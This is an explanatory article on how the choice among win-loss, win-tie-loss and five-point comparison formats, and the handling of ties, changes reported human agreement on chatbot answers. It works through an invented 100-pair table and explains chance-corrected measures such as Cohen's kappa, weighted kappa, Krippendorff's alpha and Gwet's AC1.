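# How the Rating Format Changes Measured Human Agreement on Chatbot Answers: Win-Loss, Win-Tie-Loss and Five-Point Scales

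## Comparing two chatbot answers: the three formats and what agreement means

Developers and researchers often judge chatbots by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. People do not always choose the same answer, so whoever collects the votes usually also publishes how often two people agreed. That percentage depends heavily on the options the voters had and on how the researchers handled ties. In a well-known example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions the researchers had written. They report that, on the first part of the questions, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded, based on the same collection of votes.

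### Why people compare answers, and who uses the votes

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, points out that automated metrics match people's judgments of quality poorly on open-ended tasks, which is why human preference studies are so common. A researcher could ask people for an absolute rating, which scores each answer on its own, say from 1 to 5, but people use such scales differently. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They chose comparisons because they thought it would be very hard to get so many strangers to apply the same grading rubric.

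Some evidence for that choice comes from another field, in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements about aesthetics. The average mark ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of marks that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs came somewhat closer to their group's consensus ranking, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for absolute ratings. Personal habits still affected the comparisons, as some annotators never declared a tie and one did so in more than a quarter of cases.

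The most visible product of such votes is the leaderboard. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. They turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score. The gap between two chatbots' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. The site, now called Arena, still ranks models by anonymous votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the ranking, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November 2026 with 1527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Its editors add that the votes reflect users' subjective preference, not absolute ability.

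Developers also train reward models on preference votes. A reward model predicts which answer a person would prefer, and its scores can then guide a chatbot's training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected about 1,000 comparisons from 87 people and trained a model to predict whether a user will prefer an answer that draws on stored facts about them. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers.

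The last major use is to check LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators gather several human ratings for each item, merge them into a single "gold label", and count how often the judge gives the same label.

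Disagreement among voters hurts some of these users more than others. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared screened experts with ordinary crowdworkers on MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons with two voters from each group. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models identically, because much of the disagreement cancelled out in the averages and the models were far enough apart. Jha estimates that with twenty models, changing the voters would almost certainly change at least one model's rank. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, and evaluators check a judge against individual comparisons, so neither use benefits from this cancellation. Jha tested this only for judges and conjectures that it also holds for reward models.

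### Agreement as a mark of quality and as a ceiling

Researchers often cite agreement as evidence of quality because people who independently keep choosing the same answer are probably responding to something in the answers. If they agree no more often than chance, their votes contain no shared signal to learn from. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), in which five people labelled each conversation turn, treats high agreement on two baseline systems as confirmation that the annotations were good. *TaP* (2025) had annotators choose between a win for A, a win for B and a tie, and presents agreement of nearly 80% as a favourable result. Whether that beats MT-Bench depends on how *TaP* treated ties, since it is far above MT-Bench's 63% but just short of its 81%.

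The same number then becomes a ceiling for automated judges. If two people choose alike four times out of five, nobody can expect a machine to match a person every time, and one that matches people as well as a second person would seems an acceptable stand-in. Zheng and colleagues argue this way. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with their human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the case for scoring a whole benchmark with LLM judges rests on a similar comparison. On one of the three scores, the judge reached a kappa of 0.77 with five experts, whose kappas with one another ran from 0.62 to 0.88. (Kappa is agreement rescaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.)

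A judge can exceed this ceiling merely by voting with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement between people is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives a similar warning about averages. Averaging two experts' scores smooths out some of each expert's quirks, so a judge can agree with the average better than the experts agree with each other, without being a better rater than either.

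High agreement also doesn't show that people are judging the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated from 1 to 5. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, as one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at 0.07 or less. As a result, an LLM judge's ratings correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.55) but hardly at all with the crowd's (0.04). Narayanan does not claim to know which panel was right.

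### The three formats

Zheng and colleagues print two answers to a question about norms of business etiquette in Japan. Each lists seven points, and both cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. Answer A adds advice on dress and on learning a few Japanese phrases, while Answer B adds how meetings run and the tendency to communicate indirectly.

- In the binary format, a vote records only "A is better" or "B is better".
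- In the three-way format, the options are "A is better", "tie" and "B is better".
- On a five-point comparison scale, they are "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better".

Suppose one rater, Ana, thinks the advice on dress makes A slightly better, while another, Ben, sees no difference between the two answers. On the five-point scale, Ana votes "A slightly better" and Ben votes "about the same", so they disagree. They also disagree in the win-tie-loss format, where Ana votes for A and Ben votes for a tie. In the win-loss format, Ben has to choose A or B. If he picks A, the two raters agree, although neither has changed their mind. If the researchers use the win-tie-loss votes but discard ties, Ana and Ben's votes on this pair aren't counted.

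Real interfaces vary from these types. Chatbot Arena had a "both are bad" button next to the tie button, and Zheng and colleagues merged the two when they trained a judge on its votes. NVIDIA offers a similar tool with five options, from "strongly prefer A" through "tie" to "strongly prefer B", plus one button to mark both answers as bad and another to skip. Its milder options are "prefer A" and "prefer B", without "slightly", so a rater who leans as faintly as Ana might well press "tie".

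A five-point comparison scale is easy to confuse with a five-point absolute rating. On the comparison scale, a rater makes one judgement about two answers, whereas absolute ratings score each answer separately and a researcher can subtract one score from the other to get a comparison. If Ana gives A a 4 and B a 3, and Ben gives them 3 and 2, both differences are +1 and A wins each time. Ana and Ben disagree about each answer's score but agree on the comparison. The difference can take nine values, from −4 to +4, and researchers often keep only the sign. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of dementia-care dialogue, an LLM judge scored the answers separately, and the sign of the difference matched the preference of most human raters in 81.3% of 400 pairs.

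Subtracting one answer's score from the other's produces many ties, because two answers often get the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an LLM judge's separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but the judge declared a tie on only 3.9% when it compared the same pairs directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though a reference measure favoured one answer. When the judge compared those pairs directly, it named a winner almost every time, with 78.5% accuracy. So, at least with language models, two answers can get the same score even when the judge would prefer one in a direct comparison.

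### Exact agreement, direction agreement and guessing

Zheng and colleagues define agreement between people as the probability that two different people, picked at random from those who voted on a randomly chosen question, cast the same vote. Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same category. Direction agreement is the share of cases in which they name the same winner, counting only cases in which both name one. "A much better" and "A slightly better" agree in direction but not exactly. In the binary format, the two measures are the same. MT-Bench's 63% is exact agreement in the three-way format, and its 81% is direction agreement.

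Direction agreement should be reported with its coverage, the share of comparisons that remain after ties are removed. If two raters both name a winner in 10 comparisons out of 100 and choose the same one in 9, their direction agreement is 90%, but it describes only a tenth of the comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses "directional agreement" differently, to measure one person's consistency, meaning how often they preferred the same answer when they voted on the same pair again three days later.

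Any agreement figure has to be compared with the agreement that guessing would produce. Two raters who choose at random, with every option equally likely, will match 50% of the time with two options, 33% with three and 20% with five. Zheng and colleagues print the first two of these baselines beside their results. MT-Bench's 63% agreement with three options is 30 points above its baseline, and its 81% with two options is 31 points above. Guessing alone would therefore produce most of the 18-point gap between the two figures.

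Raters do not choose every option equally often, though. The MT-Bench instructions asked people to use the tie button "sparsely". If two raters never chose a tie and voted at random, half the time for A and half for B, they would agree half the time rather than a third, even with three options available. Chance agreement accounts for such habits because it is the rate at which two raters would be expected to agree if each kept their usual mix of A votes, ties and B votes but voted independently of the other.

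### Counting the votes and casting them

A format can change an agreement figure after the voting, when researchers decide how to count the votes. In Jha's work on MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison, and Jha needed a rule for assigning a vote to a group whose two members disagreed. If every such split counts as a tie, experts and crowdworkers pick opposite winners in 2.5% of all comparisons. If splits are instead settled by putting A ahead of B and B ahead of a tie, the same votes produce opposite winners in 29.8%. Lee discards ties and finds that other ways of encoding them shrink the measured margin between two models.

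The format can also change how people vote, and recounting the same votes can't reveal this. In *SAM Audio* (2025), raters gave absolute ratings to pairs of audio outputs. Adding a question about which output they preferred changed those ratings. Raters agreed more with one another, and the gap between the two ratings grew by about 0.15 points on average. Guerdan and colleagues describe a related effect of "forced choice", their term for any task where the rater must pick exactly one option, even if one of the options is a tie. (More narrowly, the term means an interface without a tie button.) A rater who finds two options reasonable must still pick one, which adds variation to the votes that is unrelated to how people see the answers.

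For this reason, dropping ties after a three-way vote differs from removing the tie button beforehand. Dropping ties removes the comparisons that at least one rater found too close to call. A forced choice keeps them, and people like Ben vote more or less arbitrarily on them, so agreement would probably be lower. MT-Bench's 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often the same 58 people would have agreed with only two buttons, which could only be found by running the vote again.

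## One set of votes, five agreement figures: a worked example

Suppose two raters separately compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers on the five-point comparison scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave its participants these five options, but the votes below are invented, with round totals to keep the arithmetic simple. Rows show rater 1's votes and columns show rater 2's. For example, the second cell of the first row holds the five pairs on which rater 1 voted "A much better" and rater 2 voted "A slightly better".

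| Rater 1 (rows), rater 2 (columns) | A much better | A slightly better | About the same | B slightly better | B much better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| A slightly better | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| About the same | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| B slightly better | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| B much better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

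Each rater used every option as often as the other did, but not always on the same pairs. Each voted "about the same" 20 times, but both chose it for only eight pairs.

### From 42% to 79%

Exact agreement on the five-point scale is the share of pairs on the diagonal, where both raters chose the same option. That is 7 + 10 + 8 + 10 + 7 = 42 pairs out of 100, or 42%.

Exact agreement counts the other 58 pairs equally as disagreements. On 20 of them, however, the raters prefer the same answer and differ only over whether it is "much" or "slightly" better. On 24, one rater names a winner and the other sees no difference. Only 14 are reversals, where one rater prefers A and the other prefers B.

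Collapsing the votes to the three-way format merges the two A options into "A better" and the two B options into "B better":

| Rater 1 (rows), rater 2 (columns) | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| Tie | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B better | 7 | 6 | 27 |

Agreement is now 27 + 8 + 27 = 62%. On the 20 extra pairs, the raters disagreed only about strength.

The remaining three figures differ in how they treat ties. Both raters name a winner on 68 pairs, and they agree on the winner in 54 of them. Exactly one rater votes for a tie on 24 pairs, and both do on the other eight.

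Half-credit scoring gives a full point when the raters agree, half a point when exactly one of them votes for a tie, and nothing for a reversal. The total is 62 + 24/2 = 74, so agreement is 74%.

A researcher could instead replace every tie with a coin toss. When one rater has named a winner and a coin decides for the other, they match half the time, which gives 12 of the 24 pairs on average. When both voted for a tie, two separate coins also match half the time, which gives 4 of the 8. Average agreement is therefore 54 + 12 + 4 = 70%, though with 32 pairs left to chance, a single round of tosses could easily land three points higher or lower. This method is a simple model of forced choice, the interface with no tie button, and it assumes that people who would have pressed "tie" have no leaning at all. The result is four points below the half-credit figure because half credit counts all eight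 shared ties as agreement, while coin tosses count four of them on average.

Dropping ties leaves only the 68 pairs on which both raters named a winner. Agreement is 54/68, or 79%, with a coverage of 68%.

The same votes therefore give agreement figures of 42%, 62%, 70%, 74% and 79%, all calculated correctly.

### Half credit in practice

The half-credit rule is best known in this field from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. People judged which of two answers was better, or whether neither was significantly better, and the researchers measured agreement by "tie-discounted accuracy". On 50 shared examples, agreement was 82% between crowdworkers, 81% between crowdworkers and the paper's authors, and 78% between authors. GPT-4 scored 78% with the crowdworkers and 79% with the authors, and the researchers concluded that it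 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On 50 examples, the difference between 78% and 82% equals full credit on two examples, so the order of these figures means little.

An 82% half-credit score can also describe quite different groups of raters. They may have agreed exactly on 82% of pairs and picked opposite winners on the other 18%. Or they may have agreed exactly on only 64%, with one rater voting for a tie and the other picking a winner on the remaining 36%.

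Half credit also favors people who vote for ties. Someone who pressed "tie" on all 100 pairs in the invented table, without reading anything, would score 60% against either rater, because they would get full credit on that rater's 20 ties and half credit on the other 80 pairs. Someone who picked A or B at random would average 50%.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used an even more generous "soft" measure, which counts a pair as agreement if both raters made the same choice or if either had no preference. They had 33 graduate students compare pairs of chatbot responses, with two students per pair. The students made the same choice on 59% of pairs, and soft agreement was 81%. On the invented table, the soft measure would give 86%, because only the 14 reversals count as disagreement.

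The two published figures are enough to work out others. The gap between them is the 22% of pairs on which exactly one student had no preference, and giving half credit for those pairs would put agreement at 70%. "No preference" made up a fifth of all votes, so both students chose it on about 9% of pairs. With ties excluded, the students agreed about 72% of the time, less than the 81% reported for MT-Bench on the same basis. Their soft agreement is also 81%, but that figure counts every pair with a tie as agreement.

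### Merging categories and dropping ties

It is no accident that collapsing raised agreement in the example. Merging categories can never lower exact agreement, whatever the votes are.

Merging categories can't lower the percentage of pairs on which two raters agree. A merging rule assigns each fine category to one coarse category, so that "A much better" and "A slightly better" both become "A better". Votes that matched before the merger therefore still match afterward, and the number of pairs stays the same. The percentage rises by exactly the share of pairs on which the raters chose different categories that the rule then merges, which is 20% in the example.

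The proof applies to any merger of options, even one that makes no sense. Merging "A much better" with "B much better" can't lower agreement, and merging all five options into one guarantees 100%. A rise in agreement after merging is therefore no evidence that the coarser votes are better data.

Dropping ties, by contrast, changes which pairs count and can lower agreement. Suppose two raters judge ten pairs. Both vote for a tie on four, and they name the same winner on three and opposite winners on the other three. With ties included, they agree on 7 of 10 pairs, or 70%. Without ties, they agree on 3 of 6, or 50%.

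The effect of removing pairs with a tie depends on how well the raters agreed on those pairs. In the 100-pair table, they agreed on only eight of the 32 pairs with a tie (25%), compared with 79% of the other 68, so removing the pairs with a tie raises overall agreement from 62% to 79%. In the ten-pair example, the raters agreed on every pair with a tie, so removing those pairs lowers agreement.

Real data usually look more like the first case, since ties tend to fall on close comparisons, where people also disagree about whether to call a tie. Lee examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. The median share of ties was 11.4%, and pairs closer in quality tended to get more ties (the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575). These results are for models rather than single answers, but the same pattern probably holds for answers.

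The choice of rule can decide whether an LLM judge seems better or worse than a person. In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI agents rebuilt scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. An LLM judge scored each slide, while people compared two slides and voted for A, B or a tie. People picked a winner in 2,990 of 4,270 votes, and the judge gave that slide the higher score 72.4% of the time. With ties included, the judge and the people agreed 51% to 53% of the time, depending on how close two scores had to be to count as a tie. The researchers made 72.4% their main figure, reasoning that people often vote for ties and the judge rarely gives two slides the same score.

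That is a reasonable choice, but they then compare the resulting figure with how often people agreed with one another. People agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged, so they conclude that the judge agrees with a person more often than a second person does. But 59.1% is 91 of all 154 pairs, so the human figure seems to include ties. If it does, the matching figure for the judge is 51% to 53%, and the judge agrees with a person less often than a second person does.

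### What people do without a tie button

Removing the tie button before the vote can change the votes themselves. Some people press "tie" to avoid the effort of deciding, and some who would have pressed it will look harder and find a real difference if they have to choose.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People were most likely to choose "no opinion" when they had less education, put little effort into the survey, or were answering questions late in it. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. They concluded that offering it may hide some meaningful opinions.

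An experiment in a 1992 European survey points the other way. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, found that a middle option on agree/disagree questions reduced random error in the answers and did not affect their validity. The difference between a middle option and "no opinion" may explain some of the conflict. A tie button on a chatbot comparison could serve as either, since a rater may press it after deciding that two answers are equally good or because they have no idea. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a third possibility, a person who leans one way but doesn't want to make the effort to settle on an answer.

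Even with a tie button, some raters who are guessing still pick a winner. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues write in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that it is well established that many people report a preference between two identical samples even when they could say they have none.

Hui and Berberich (2017) compared the two formats fairly directly for search-engine evaluation in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*. They paid crowdworkers to say which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. One job had two buttons, and another added a third for "equivalent". Both jobs used the same 792 pairs of pages, with at least three workers per pair. They do not report assigning workers to the jobs at random, so some of the difference between the results may come from the workers rather than the buttons.

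With a tie button, workers called a tie in 39% of votes, and their kappa was 0.253. Without it, kappa was 0.498. Based on the published shares of each vote, these kappas correspond to very roughly 50% raw agreement with the tie button and 75% without it.

Hui and Berberich then merged options in the three-button votes to find out where the disagreement came from. Merging ties with votes for A gave a kappa of 0.247, and merging them with votes for B gave 0.266. Neither merge changed kappa much. The first figure is slightly lower than before, which is possible because the proof about merging covers raw agreement, not kappa. But when they merged A with B, leaving only tie or no tie, kappa fell to 0.073, barely above chance, so workers agreed little on how big a difference between two answers must be to rule out a tie.

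These data also allow a check on the coin-toss model. Trained assessors at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, had already graded every page, and their grades favoured one page in 576 of the pairs. On those pairs, the combined verdict of the workers with three buttons matched TREC's preference 62% of the time, was a tie 31% of the time and was the opposite 7% of the time. Dropping the ties would give 90% agreement with TREC, and breaking them by coin toss would give 77%. The workers who had only two buttons reached 81%. As expected, this is much lower than the figure from dropping ties. It is also somewhat higher than the figure from coin tosses, which suggests that many workers who press "tie" do lean towards one page, and that their leaning is right more often than not.

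The agreement figures also depend on how TREC's own ties are counted. Over all 792 pairs, the two-button workers matched TREC 59% of the time and the three-button workers 61%, but the two-button workers could not match TREC on the 216 pairs it had graded as equal. When Hui and Berberich assumed that these workers would have been right on half of those pairs, the two-button figure rose to 74%. They concluded that the tie button had made the crowd's judgements worse. The comparison on the other 576 pairs is safer, because the 216 pairs are treated differently in the two jobs. It shows a smaller gap once the three-button workers' ties get half credit.

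An experiment on a simpler task did control who used which format. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two images had more dots. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. All 254 participants used both formats in random order, one with a "not sure" button and one without. The researchers discarded 19 unreliable participants, which left 9,332 answers in each format.

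People pressed "not sure" on 10% of the comparisons, from 14% on the hardest pairs to 6% on the easiest. Adding up the published counts gives an accuracy of 72.5% with the "not sure" answers dropped, 71.7% when people had to choose, and 70.3% with each "not sure" counted as half right. The order is the same as in the search experiment, but the gaps are much smaller. On the hardest pairs, where the images differed by two dots, 86% of answers still named a winner and were right 52.5% of the time, so most of the people who were guessing did not press the button.

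Jenadeleh and colleagues nonetheless favour the "not sure" button. Their statistical model fitted the data better with it, and participants rated the task as slightly less mentally demanding (a median of 75 out of 100, against 77.5 without it). In their analysis, they split the "not sure" answers equally between right and wrong, a practice they trace to Gustav Fechner, who divided his subjects' undecided answers between the two options more than 150 years ago.

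*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) uses simulation to test the effect of splitting ties. The simulated observers chose "no preference" whenever the difference between two options fell below a threshold, and each of these votes was counted as half a vote for each option. The estimates became more precise but understated the real differences, because the observers had reported small differences as none.

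The size of these effects may not carry over from dots and search results to chatbot answers. The nearest evidence on chatbots comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose students also rated each response on its own from 1 to 5, at a different time. When the researchers used these ratings to work out which response each student preferred, or whether the two tied, the result matched the same student's direct comparison only 60% of the time. Part of that mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the format stayed the same, participants preferred the same answer as before only 68% of the time.

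## Correcting agreement for chance and for near misses

Part of the fall from 79% to 42% in the invented table has nothing to do with how well the two raters agree. With more options to choose from, they are less likely to match by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

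The top line is how far the raters got above chance, and the bottom line is how far they could have got.

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each option. On the five-point scale, each rater chose "A much better" 15% of the time. If they voted independently, both would choose it on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of pairs. Doing the same for the other four options and adding the results gives a chance agreement of 2.25 + 6.25 + 4 + 6.25 + 2.25 = 21%.

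| Invented table | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way, ties dropped | 79% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Three-way | 62% | 36% | 0.41 |
| Five-point | 42% | 21% | 0.27 |

So chance correction does not remove the drop. The raters' margin over chance shrinks only from 29 points to 21, but the room above chance grows from 50 points to 79, and kappa is the margin as a share of the room. (This is also why simply subtracting the guessing rate, as with the MT-Bench figures earlier, makes two formats look more alike than kappa does.)

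Some of what remains comes from dropping ties. The rest comes from near misses, which kappa, like exact agreement, treats as complete failures.

### Merging options can lower kappa

Merging options never lowers raw agreement, but it can lower kappa. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that practically every table with three or more options contains one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. One of his examples sorts 3,500 British fathers and sons into five categories of occupational status, with a kappa of 0.182. Merging four of the categories raises kappa to 0.406, while a different merger of the five into two groups lowers it to −0.282.

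Merging two options can raise or lower kappa, depending on how often the raters split between them, with one choosing the first option and the other the second. Kappa rises if the observed share of such splits, divided by the share expected by chance, is higher than the same ratio for all disagreements together. In the invented table, the ratio for all disagreements is 58/79, or 0.73. The raters split between "A much better" and "A slightly better" on 10 pairs, against 7.5 expected by chance, a ratio of 1.33, so merging those two raises kappa. They split between "A much better" and "B much better" on only 2 pairs, against 4.5 expected. Merging these opposite verdicts would be senseless, and it would raise raw agreement from 42% to 44% but lower kappa from 0.27 to 0.25.

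A rise in kappa after a merger therefore shows that raters have trouble telling those two options apart. Warrens warns against redesigning a scale on that basis alone, because the merged version may be more reliable but lose the distinction people cared about.

Other ways of estimating chance agreement have the same weakness. The coefficient S takes chance agreement to be one divided by the number of options, and *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that it is always possible to raise S by merging certain options.

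### Partial credit

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the coefficient so that researchers could give partial credit for disagreements they consider less serious. The half-credit rule from *LIMA*, which gave 74% on the invented table, is a simple case of this weighting. Two raters with the same rating habits would score 52% by chance, so the corrected figure is 0.46.

The correction also removes the advantage of always voting "tie". With half credit, such a rater reaches 60% agreement, but the agreement expected by chance is also 60%, so the weighted kappa is zero.

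With five options, there are two common ways to set the credit. Linear weights take off a quarter for each step between the two votes. Quadratic weights take off the square of the distance, so one step costs only a sixteenth. van Oest (2022), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, writes out both sets for a five-point scale:

| Steps apart | Pairs in the invented table | Linear credit | Quadratic credit |
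|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the five-point scale, linear weights give 79% agreement, against 63% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.43. Quadratic weights give 90%, against 79% by chance, for a kappa of 0.54. On the three-way votes, quadratic weights give 80%, against 60% by chance, for a kappa of 0.50. Measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, the same two raters agree slightly better on the five-point scale than on the three-way one.

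Both schemes assume that the labels are equally spaced, i.e. that "much better" is as far from "slightly better" as "slightly better" is from "about the same". The wording doesn't guarantee this. Both schemes also treat votes for "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" as two steps apart, the same distance as between "A much better" and "about the same". Quadratic weights give both pairs of votes 75% credit, even though the raters in the first pair chose opposite winners. Giving credit for opposite winners is unsuitable if only the direction of each vote will be used later, for instance to train a reward model on winners and losers.

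*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* describes both schemes as ad hoc in origin, but says the resulting coefficients turned out to have simple interpretations. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, gives the interpretation for linear weights. A five-point scale can be cut in two at four places, and each cut has its own ordinary kappa. Linearly weighted kappa is an average of these four, with more weight on cuts where chance agreement is lower. In the invented table, cutting between "A much better" and everything else gives a kappa of 0.37, and cutting between the two A options and everything else gives 0.46. The other two cuts mirror these, and the weighted average is 0.43. The separate kappas are more useful than the average because they show that these raters agree better on whether A wins than on whether A wins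 by a lot.

Quadratic kappa is close to a correlation. When two raters use each option as often as each other, as they do in the invented table, it equals the ordinary correlation between their votes scored from 1 to 5. If one rater consistently votes further towards A than the other, that shift lowers quadratic kappa but not the correlation.

The choice of weights can change how a study describes its agreement. Quadratic weights gave the higher kappa in 19 of 20 published tables that van Oest cites, and van Oest warns that researchers may pick lenient weights to make their agreement look good. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated exercises from 1 to 5. Kappa for these ratings was 0.58 with linear weights, which the researchers called "moderate", and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which they called "substantial".

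Those words come from a scale by Landis and Koch, which runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* argues against applying one set of labels to kappas with different weightings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports quadratic kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two collections of chatbot comparisons. The same caution applies to these figures, since unweighted kappas would probably be lower.

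### More raters, and votes that mostly go one way

Cohen's kappa compares the votes of two identifiable people who both rated every pair, but preference datasets often don't have two such people. In HelpSteer2, one of the two collections in *Diverging Preferences*, three to five people rated each pair, and none of them can be identified as "rater 1".

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated from all raters' votes pooled together. It works with any number of raters, with missing votes, and with whatever measure of distance suits the data (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*). Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) propose it as the standard reliability measure because of this flexibility in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*.

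Despite its flexibility, alpha still depends on how near misses are counted. On the invented five-point table, it is 0.27 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.54 with squared distances, the same as the two kappas to two decimals. Readers therefore need to know the distance measure to interpret an alpha, much as they need to know the rule for ties to interpret a percentage.

A different problem arises when most votes go to one option. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, work out how chance agreement grows with the imbalance. If two raters vote independently and each picks the same option half the time, they agree on 50% of cases. If each picks it 70% of the time, they agree on 58%, and at 90% they agree on 82%. Agreement can then exceed chance by only a small margin, and a few disagreements can bring it down to the chance level. Gwet (2008), in *Computing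 inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters classified 125 people as positive or negative. Both said "positive" for 118 and they disagreed on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is slightly below zero. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, a study of animal-welfare assessments, found that the same can happen with three options.

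In chatbot comparisons, the size of the problem depends on how researchers label the votes. Suppose two raters compare a strong model with a weak one on 100 questions. Both prefer the strong model on 85, both prefer the weak one on 5, and they disagree on 10. If the researchers record which model won, each rater chooses the strong model 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is 0.44. If they instead put each model on the left half the time and record which side won, each rater chooses "left" about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.80.

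Both figures are correct. The first excludes agreement that arises only because both raters know that one model is generally better, so it measures whether they agree on which questions are exceptions. The second includes that agreement. A paper that reports kappa for a lopsided comparison should therefore state which labels it used.

Gwet's solution, a coefficient called AC1, changes the estimate of chance agreement. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a guesser is equally likely to pick either option. The data don't show who guessed, so Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from the spread of the votes, treating a more even split as a sign of more guessing. With two options, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for one of them. For the 125 people, this is about 5%, and AC1 is 0.94.

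Vach and Gerke object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*, so AC1 can be high even when the votes are unrelated. Two independent raters who each pick the same option 90% of the time have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. If they disagree as often as those 90% rates allow, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

AC1 also suits chatbot comparisons poorly. When researchers randomise the sides, left and right split evenly whether or not anyone is guessing, so the even split gives Gwet's method little basis for estimating chance agreement. This problem matters less in practice than it might. On the invented table, where the votes are balanced, AC1 is 0.59 with ties dropped, 0.44 in the three-way format and 0.28 on the five-point scale, all close to the corresponding kappas.

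### Impressions behind the votes

Another approach starts from what raters think before they choose a rating. *Combining and Splitting Categories* quotes the statistician Peter McCullagh's description of ordered categories as "contiguous intervals on some continuous scale". In this view, each rater comparing two chatbot answers forms an impression of how much better A is than B, positive if A is better and negative if B is, but reports only the interval it falls into. A forced choice has two intervals, divided at zero, and a five-point scale has five.

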